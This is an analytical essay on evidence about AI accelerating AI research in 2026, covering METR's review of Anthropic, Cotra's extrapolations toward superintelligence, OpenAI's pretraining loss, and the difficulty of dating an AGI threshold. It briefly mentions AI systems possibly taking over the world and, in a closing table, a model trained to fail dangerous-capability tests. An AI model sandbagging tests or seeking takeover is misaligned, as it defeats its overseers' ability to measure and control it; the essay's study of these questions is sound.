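None of these improvements shows that AI closed the gaps by improving itself. Over the same period, people at AI companies chose many of the targets, bought more chips and collected more data. Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index also came from changes in the testing, as the Center for AI Safety gave the agents stronger supporting software, including a critic. Each agent could use more than 30 professional programs for up to 24 hours, with a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

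The rise to 41.3% took 13 months, but measuring AI's effect on it requires an estimate of how long it would have taken without AI's help. If AI made progress 1.3 times faster throughout, people working without it would have needed about 17 months, so the gap would have closed anyway, four months later. If AI made progress five times faster, they would have needed more than five years. The scores alone are compatible with either speedup.

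Gaps in games, freelance work and robot control all narrowed within about a year. This supports part of claim 4, since it is evidence against the idea that AI's weaknesses are permanent. But faster AI research would close some gaps much sooner than others. It would probably make quick progress wherever a computer can grade the results, but elsewhere it would have to wait for customers to respond, cells to grow or factories to produce things.

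### Whether every gap has to close

The gaps that matter depend on the endpoint being considered. A system could become superhuman at AI research, superhuman at nearly all cognitive work, or independent of human labour, and each requires different abilities.

A superhuman AI researcher could be bad at laundry and have little of interest to say about poetry. But it would probably have to guess less often than GPT-6.2 Astra does, since a researcher who makes up results misleads everyone who builds on them.

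Superintelligence would also require closing most of the gaps in judgement and in the ability to carry out long projects. Its definition covers "nearly all" cognitive work, which allows a few exceptions and doesn't include dexterity. A superintelligent AI that couldn't handle lab equipment could ask people to run its biology experiments, though it would have to wait for them.

Independence from human labour is the most physically demanding of the three. Cotra proposed it in January 2026 as a clearer milestone than AGI. She describes a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a set of AI systems and supporting machines that could make more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, make chips and put up buildings. More efficient software could let existing chips run more copies for a while, but the population would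 eventually need more hardware. As with Jones's weak links, one part that no robot could replace might stop the whole system.

This milestone also depends on what people have built. If AI could run every power station and chip factory but people still did some of the work, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra sees this as an advantage of her definition, because she expects the companies that make AI and chips to automate within a couple of years of being able to. She writes that people who strongly doubt this have a real and important disagreement with her about the future of AI.

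A system could be superintelligent without being self-sufficient if it relied on people for physical work. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world while still depending on people for this. A population of AI systems could also be self-sufficient without being superintelligent, at least at first. It could maintain its machines and reproduce without being better than the best human novelists, although Cotra expects that it would need scientific discoveries far beyond what people have made to keep growing for long.

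Cotra thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Even this milestone may not have a clear date. She expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, so nobody can be sure how hard those people would be to replace.

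## How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

Claim 3 of the rival argument is that AI already speeds up AI research and that the gain can compound. Outsiders got their best chance so far to check the first half of that claim in late 2026, when Anthropic let staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, examine its internal records.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team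 interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

The public part of the evidence is mostly a capability index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benchmarks become saturated too quickly for any one of them to track progress over several years. An index gets around this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores:

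$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

- C is the model's capability, in index points.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

If a is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model 10 points above that difficulty should score 73%, one 30 points above it 95%, and one 40 points above it 98%. Ten points of capability add 23 percentage points to the score in the middle of the range but only about three near the top. Two models that took different tests can still be compared if enough other models link the tests. But when most benchmarks are nearly saturated, small errors in the scores become large errors in the index, and METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

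The AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval allows for chance variation under one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

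METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other factors probably contributed to the gains of late 2025.

The progress multiplier compares the present pace with what the pace would be without AI's help. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.72, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 and the multiplier about 1.6. This leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025. Even 1.6 is more than some specialists had expected. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

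Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more for the cause of the acceleration than for its size.

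### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her inference has three steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

She starts with the two things that make a model better: more compute for training it, and algorithms that use the compute more efficiently. Multiplying them gives "effective compute". Doubling both is like training a model of the old design with four times the compute. Cotra assumes that progress follows effective compute and that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so better algorithms must have supplied all of the extra speed:

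$$\text{algorithmic speed-up} = \frac{m - c}{1 - c}$$

Here m is the progress multiplier and c is the share of earlier progress that came from growth in training compute. If that share was half, algorithms used to supply half of the old pace and must now supply 1.5 times the old pace, which is three times as much. If the share was a third, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

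Cotra then works out how much labour this would take. Research also requires compute for experiments, and she assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute are equally important. Research output is then the square root of their product. If AI adds labour but no chips, labour has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

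These two steps magnify any error in the starting figure. The table applies them to several progress multipliers, with c between a third and a half.

| Progress multiplier | Algorithmic speed-up | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.6 | 1.9 to 2.2 | 3.6 to 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 therefore allows a labour uplift of 2 to 25. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the uplift is probably 4 or 5, near the bottom of Cotra's range.

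The Cobb-Douglas assumption matters just as much. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and compute, even unlimited labour could only double research output, so algorithms could never improve 2.5 times as fast. If METR is right about AI's part in the acceleration, labour can replace compute more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies. Anthropic's view in April was very different from Cotra's. It estimated that AI would need to provide a roughly 40-fold uplift to double overall progress, about ten times the fourfold uplift its staff were then reporting.

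Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. She suggests that after several months the uplift might have to be about 10. For example, if a typical improvement took 1.3 times as much research as it did when the acceleration began, labour would have to rise by a further factor of 1.3 squared, or about 1.7, which would turn an uplift of 6 into about 10. The 1.3 is only an illustration, and Cotra says that substantially more or less than 10 is plausible.

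She uses "a tenfold uplift" to mean that researchers get as much done as if each had ten days for every day that passes. This is more demanding than having ten times the staff, because ten people get in each other's way and rarely do ten times the valuable work of one.

### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

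AI's progress in that time would depend on how quickly the pace increases. If the pace starts at twice the old one, one more year would bring the following amounts of progress.

| What happens to the pace | Years of earlier progress in the next year |
|---|---|
| Stays at twice the old pace | 2 |
| Doubles once during the year | 2.9 |
| Doubles every six months | 4.3 |
| Doubles every three months | 10.8 |

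The pace of AI progress roughly doubled in the year to October 2026. If it doubled again over the next year, that year would bring roughly three years' worth of progress at the October 2025 pace. That might be enough for superintelligence, but nobody knows how much progress is needed. If superintelligence would have taken ten years at the October 2025 pace, getting there by October 2027 would require the pace to double about every three months.

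The data so far don't show that kind of increase. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's scores on the ordinary Epoch index look like two roughly straight lines with a bend in late 2025. A compounding acceleration should eventually bend the second line upwards, though a year of noisy scores might not reveal a gentle bend. Also, as in Cotra's last step, if ideas are getting harder to find, even a straight line means that AI is helping more each month. The line will bend upwards only if that help grows faster than the difficulty, which is the same as returns to research being above 1.

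Cotra also extrapolates from a measure of well-specified tasks to all of superintelligence. Index scores could rise two or three times as fast while a model's judgement about businesses, books or research problems improved much more slowly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the details about bottlenecks are redacted. Cotra's extrapolation is a fair warning of what could happen if the feedback loop is strong, but it isn't evidence that the loop is that strong.

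### What Anthropic's staff reported

Researchers can also estimate their own labour uplift. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Informal polls on the company's Slack in October included answers as high as 12 times, which Cotra notes is close to her own estimate of 10. METR gave those answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long.

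Cotra's first two steps, run in reverse, imply that a labour uplift of 4 doubles the speed of algorithmic progress and makes overall progress 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the progress multiplier of 1.6 implied by METR's figures. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the poll took place seven months before the assessment ended and the models improved in between.

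People are poor at this sort of estimate because they have to imagine doing months of work without a tool they use all day. METR (2026), reporting on its own survey of AI users, calls respondents' trouble with complex quantitative questions the most severe problem with surveys. METR (2026) also thought a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way they were framed.

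AI also changes which work people choose to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic cites this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done. The fixes had some value, but probably less than four years of an engineer's time on the company's priorities, so counting them as four years of extra output would probably overstate the speedup by a lot.

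A randomised trial avoids these problems by letting people use AI on some tasks and not others, then timing the work. In METR's early 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR began a larger trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gained the most were presumably the most reluctant, so the results probably understate the benefit. Timing was also unreliable because some developers ran several agents at once. Surveys may instead overstate the benefit, and neither they nor the newer trial provides a good estimate for late 2026.

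### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next piece of a text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss is usually the average of −ln p, also called log-perplexity, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct piece, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

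In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using loss to compare progress across companies. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

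METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The acceleration is especially striking because standard scaling laws suggest that loss should fall more slowly as it gets lower.

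Loss measures only the base model, not what developers add in post-training, so OpenAI's models were not necessarily improving seven times as fast. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of that 22-point gain.

The slow early line also makes the later one look more dramatic. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, which would take more than three years at 0.022 a year, so OpenAI's base models probably improved very little for a long time after GPT-4. Another pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), gives an explanation that fits this in *gw's Shortform*, saying it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the base model of about March 2026, code-named Spud,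 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used spare compute to train larger models in quick succession.

If gw is right, loss should fall quickly until OpenAI has caught up, then more slowly. If AI is finding the improvements, the fall should continue or steepen after that point. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances, similar to the one AI had brought in mathematics, could conceivably come in pre-training "as soon as 2027". That suggests he didn't think AI had already produced one in pre-training in 2026.

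In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the compute used to train them. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

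Kaplan's statement helps Cotra's case by making better algorithms a more credible source of the acceleration. But it also weakens her case, because if training compute supplied only a fifth of earlier progress, algorithms would need to improve just 2.25 times as fast to double the overall pace, and the labour uplift in her second step would be about 5 instead of 6 to 9. Kaplan also did not specify whether people or AI systems found the better algorithms.

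### Other explanations for the acceleration

If larger training runs had caused Anthropic's acceleration, training compute should have started to grow faster at about the same time. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and Kaplan's figures support that conclusion. More compute for experiments is harder to rule out as a cause. If Anthropic's researchers suddenly had many more chips for testing ideas, they could have found better algorithms sooner without help from AI. Cotra's second step would then overstate the labour uplift.

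Companies might also have trained their models more heavily for the kinds of task in the index, which METR lists as a reason its estimate could be too high. If so, scores should rise faster on the index than on work that developers didn't train for. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Claude's best result on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November, which is hard to explain by training for other benchmarks. But none of the newest models met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff's work.

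One unusually good model could also make the trend look faster. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the old trend in April 2026, and Anthropic said at the time that human research explained the gains it could identify. If Mythos was a one-off, scores should have jumped once and then risen at their old rate. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit this pattern, but says that the unreleased models in METR's data do not. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. That would still be an acceleration, though smaller than METR's.

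nostalgebraist has a more specific rival explanation. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning models, and nobody attributed that to coding agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed. Perhaps Anthropic was simply getting the same benefit later. The frontier of the whole industry would then have sped up once, in 2024, with a different company in the lead afterwards.

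This explanation fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and it predicts that Anthropic's progress will stay on its new straight line. If AI is the main cause and its help keeps growing faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, the line should steepen again, and progress should speed up similarly at other companies with equally good models. We can't tell from OpenAI's loss record which explanation is right. Its break in 2026 is a separate speed-up, since reinforcement learning doesn't affect pretraining loss, but the backlog that gw describes might explain it.

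Finally, the period may be too short. In May 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an acceleration led by Anthropic was possible but that it was too early to tell. He also showed that the combined growth of several companies can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. The combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a bigger part of it. METR's main estimate avoids this problem because it covers one company, and by October it had a full year of data. If the acceleration was only noise, later models should fall back towards the old trend.

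No single alternative explanation accounts for the whole rise in scores, but Mythos, late reasoning training and some tuning to benchmarks could together explain much of it. METR still believed that AI was the main cause after seeing evidence that its critics haven't seen. That judgment deserves some weight, but it isn't a substitute for publishing the evidence.

### Human direction or a closed loop

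None of this evidence shows AI improving itself without human direction. METR found that AI working alone could not yet make major contributions to the parts of model training that matter most, although researchers reported "signs of life". At Anthropic, people still chose the goals and judged the results.

By Amdahl's law, the company's researchers could get a tenfold labour uplift only if the tasks that AI doesn't speed up had taken no more than a tenth of their time before. Unless AI also sped up choosing problems, discussing results and deciding what to drop, those tasks could have taken only about half a day of a five-day week before AI. With a fourfold uplift, they could have taken up to a quarter of the week, which seems easier to reconcile with METR's finding that AI still needed people for the most important work.

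Company data should also differ between the two arrangements. While people direct the work, hiring more good researchers should still help, and progress should slow when the people in charge can't keep up with the agents' results. In a closed loop, adding chips would add AI researchers, and a hiring freeze would hardly matter. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. If that happens and returns to research are above 1, Anthropic's progress should speed up again without a matching increase in staff or chips.

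## Whether anyone would notice the crossing

Even an acceleration that strong might not produce a day when anyone could say that AGI had arrived. People who dislike the term sometimes compare AI with ordinary machinery. Nobody can name the day when machines became better than people at physical work. Mechanical diggers have outperformed people with shovels for well over a century, but people still sew most clothes because cloth is hard for machines to handle. AI could likewise become better than nearly everyone at nearly everything without anyone being able to say when it happened.

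The comparison makes it plausible that the crossing would have no clear moment, but it is weaker support for the idea that no one would notice it. The Industrial Revolution didn't begin on a single day either, yet people living in Manchester in 1850 knew that something had changed.

### The paradox of the heap

One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap never seems to make it one. If you apply that rule often enough, it follows that a million grains are not a heap. This puzzle goes back to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The same puzzle can be posed for AI, because training consists of many tiny adjustments to a network's weights. By the same reasoning, if no single adjustment turns a system into an AGI, no amount of training could.

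The conclusion is false for sand, so something must be wrong with the reasoning, but philosophers disagree about what. Some think there is an exact number of grains that makes a heap, but nobody can find out what it is. Others think truth comes in degrees, so "one more grain makes no difference" is very slightly false, and 10,000 such errors can add up to a complete one. A third group counts a statement about heaps as true only if it holds under every reasonable way of making the word exact. "Some grain made the difference" passes that test because every exact definition picks out a grain, but no statement that a particular grain made the difference passes, because different definitions pick out different grains.

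If the first group is right, AGI will have an exact arrival date that nobody can discover. If either of the others is right, there will be a borderline period, and picking any single day within it would be arbitrary. People could still correctly say that AGI arrived in a certain decade. All three views allow that AGI could arrive and that people could tell afterwards that it had.

AI also differs from sand in two ways. Companies release months of improvement at once, so one new model might skip the whole borderline period, and its release date would then be a good enough date for the crossing. But people can disagree even about which of two AI systems is closer to AGI, because each system is much better at some tasks than others, whereas everyone agrees which of two piles of sand is bigger because all grains count equally.

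A numerical threshold would remove the vagueness. For example, a law could define a heap as at least 10,000 grains. But someone who could only estimate the number of grains to within 30% would still not know when a pile had reached that threshold.

### No fire alarm

In October 2017 Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that no event would serve as a fire alarm for AGI. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in 38% of the groups. Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

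Yudkowsky's explanation was that people look at each other to decide whether to worry, and everyone sees others looking calm. A fire alarm solves this problem, even for people who already smell smoke, because everyone knows that the others have heard it too and nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no such alarm for AGI, because he thought experts would keep disagreeing until it arrived and perhaps afterwards.

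He had also asked a panel of AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them suggested putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and solving puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Language models mastered such puzzles within a few years but still struggled to load a simulated dishwasher in 2026, and neither result showed how close AGI was.

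The announcements of September 2026 fit Yudkowsky's prediction well, since they led to argument but no common response. But his argument is more about permission to act than about knowledge, and an institution can sometimes give that permission. Evidence that smoking causes lung cancer had been building for more than a decade when the US Surgeon General's 1964 report made the danger official. A company that writes down in advance what it will treat as a warning is trying to build this kind of alarm.

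### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's attempt is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls a voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks. The version in force since 8 July 2026 includes a threshold for automated AI research that doesn't depend on any definition of AGI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways, one of which is to have a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

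The other is to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic has to compare its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it had seen before such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling.

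This second route matters because full automation is a late warning sign. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected that the argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it.

In the public version of its next risk report, released on 14 August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE quotes the company's admission that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. One reason, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), was that its best task-based tests were saturated.

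Anthropic was less definite in the unpublished version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 there and called it more likely too high than too low, then added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of the leading indicators in the unpublished version implied a factor of 1.97. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is 11 days of progress at the old pace.

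METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its next statements came in securities filings. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its estimate that the pace had roughly doubled on 5 November. The next day Cotra wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

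On 10 November, Anthropic said in a further amendment to its share prospectus that it had determined it had met the threshold, because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. He found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

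METR thinks the threshold had plausibly been crossed by a date nearly four months before Anthropic's announcement. At twice the old pace, those months would hold almost eight months of progress at the old rate. The delay occurred even though the threshold was a number, the company had good internal data and inspectors were reading that data. The announcement did not date the crossing, and the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when it expected it.

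People did notice, though. In August the public knew only that Anthropic put the factor below 2. By November the public knew that one of the company's indicators had come within 2% of the threshold in the summer, and that Anthropic now considered the threshold met. Measurement and Anthropic's decision to let outsiders read the private version made this possible. The argument about whether GPT-6 Astra was an AGI gave the public no comparable information.

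### Why the news comes late

A measured rate of progress is an average over the past, so it lags behind a pace that is still rising. dprkay puts the recent trend on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, at 29 points a year, which makes the old trend about 15. Suppose the pace rose steadily from 15 to 30 points a year over 12 months. Halfway through, progress would be 50% faster than before, but the models would be only about two points ahead of the old trend, slightly more than the 1.6 or 1.7 points dprkay found between models that seemed to be versions of each other. By the end of the year, the pace would have doubled, but the year's average would be only 1.5 times the old pace.

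The answer also depends on the scale. If three yearly models score 100, 110 and 130, progress was twice as fast in the second year. Another index might rank the models in the same order but score them 100, 115 and 130, which would show no acceleration. Benchmarks are much better at showing which model is ahead than how far ahead it is. The pretraining losses that Cotra and Denain analysed give an acceleration of about seven times for OpenAI's base models, so there would have been little dispute that progress on that measure had passed a threshold of 2.

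Evaluators also run out of tasks hard enough to find a model's limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged the model unlikely to be able to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model misread some detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success in an open-ended task. But METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone.

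Measurements can be very uncertain near the top of a test. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) later found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however he analysed the data. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A government that set a threshold of 100 hours could therefore date the crossing about five months too early or too late, even if it knew the rate of growth almost exactly.

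METR staff tried to catch up with new tests in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. METR added tasks that would take people far longer and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, a model had to design a new test of AI ability. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

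Longer tasks raise the ceiling for a while, but judgement tasks are hard to use for a different reason. People have to grade them, which is slow, and a grade of "borderline" can be disputed. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such work to stay difficult to establish. If judgement is the last part of AI research to be automated, progress just before full automation may be the hardest to measure.

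Two careful people could choose the same threshold and report the crossing years apart, because results from real work can differ enormously from results on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used capability scores and METR's horizons to forecast how long a task AI could complete 80% of the time, and compared the forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The forecast lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so even if OpenAI's figure doubled every four months, it would reach any given length about 20 months after the forecast did. Naam finds that it has been growing much more slowly than the forecasts imply.

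The public is further behind because companies use their strongest models before releasing them. Brinsa notes that METR counted a model's working life from the day most of Anthropic's staff got access to it, a date that doesn't appear in any launch announcement. The published estimates of Anthropic's acceleration depended on models in use before their release. Mowshowitz traces the estimates from at least 1.5 in September to about 1.7 in the documentation for a smaller model, and then to 1.9 after METR added recent internal models. METR never tried the unreleased models itself.

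Redactions then remove much of the evidence that does reach outsiders. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic withholds whatever might help its rivals, and evidence of what causes acceleration would be useful to them, so it will tend to stay secret.

Standards also change after an AI passes a test. Sometimes people learn that the test was easier than they thought and reasonably stop treating it as proof of general intelligence, but sometimes they just don't want to concede. One way to tell which is happening is to check whether anybody stated the stricter standard before the result. ARC Prize had done so when it launched ARC-AGI-3, so it wasn't changing the standard after the fact when it declined to call Astra an AGI.

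Finally, almost everyone in a position to announce a crossing has something to gain or lose from it. A week after Anthropic's determination, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or $56 billion to $62.5 billion in total. Accelerating research might attract investors. But a company can also be sued for leaving a known risk out of a prospectus, which is a reason to announce the acceleration whether or not it helps sell shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for the industry to slow down, and faster progress makes that argument more urgent. A reason not to announce is that meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to do more, including recording critical development work and using AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and by AI systems. Because these motives conflict,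 none of them is enough to show that the determination was wrong.

### Forecasts and contracts that need a date

A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus asks when someone will first devise, test and publicly announce a general AI system. The system has to pass a two-hour conversation test against expert judges, do well on a broad exam and on programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. The date therefore depends on whichever of the four tests AI passes last, and on someone running all of them. The question would stay open if an AI had taken over its developer's research but couldn't assemble the car, or if the developer kept the AI secret, so a forecaster could predict the important events correctly and still lose points.

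For several years, billions of dollars also depended on what counted as AGI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from a delay. In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. That definition is easier to check than the one in OpenAI's charter, but profits also depend on prices. If three companies built equally capable systems and undercut each other, all three systems might fail to qualify.

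In October 2025 the companies changed the contract so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel agreed, but OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel had verified AGI. In April 2026 the companies dropped that condition. The payments now run until 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technology achieves. So when Greg Brockman said in September that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, this did not affect what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

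Over seven years, the contract relied first on a board's judgement, then on a sum of money, then on a panel of experts, and finally on a fixed date. The companies never worked out how to recognise AGI, and with a fixed date they no longer had to. That is sensible for a licence, but it doesn't help anyone worried about what a system can do.

### Alternatives to an AGI threshold

For safety, people can instead watch the things that made AGI seem important. Each of the alternatives has its own weaknesses.

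| What to watch | How people could miss the crossing | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster research is going | The measured average lags behind the current pace | Choose a flattering baseline or index |
| The share of AI research that AI does | The decisions that matter may be a small part of the work | Count routine work, or have a person sign off on everything |
| Specific dangerous abilities | Nobody tests for the right ability, or the testers give the system poor tools | Test a weaker version, or train the model to fail the test |
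| Several graded levels | The tests for the top levels become saturated | Choose tasks that suit the system |

Research speed is the closest of these to the rival argument because it measures the loop itself. Its baseline is weak, since nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would be progressing without AI. Anthropic's policy also uses the fastest earlier period for comparison, which makes the threshold harder to reach. For example, if progress averaged 15 points a year but reached 18 in the fastest period, a pace of 29 would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest pace.

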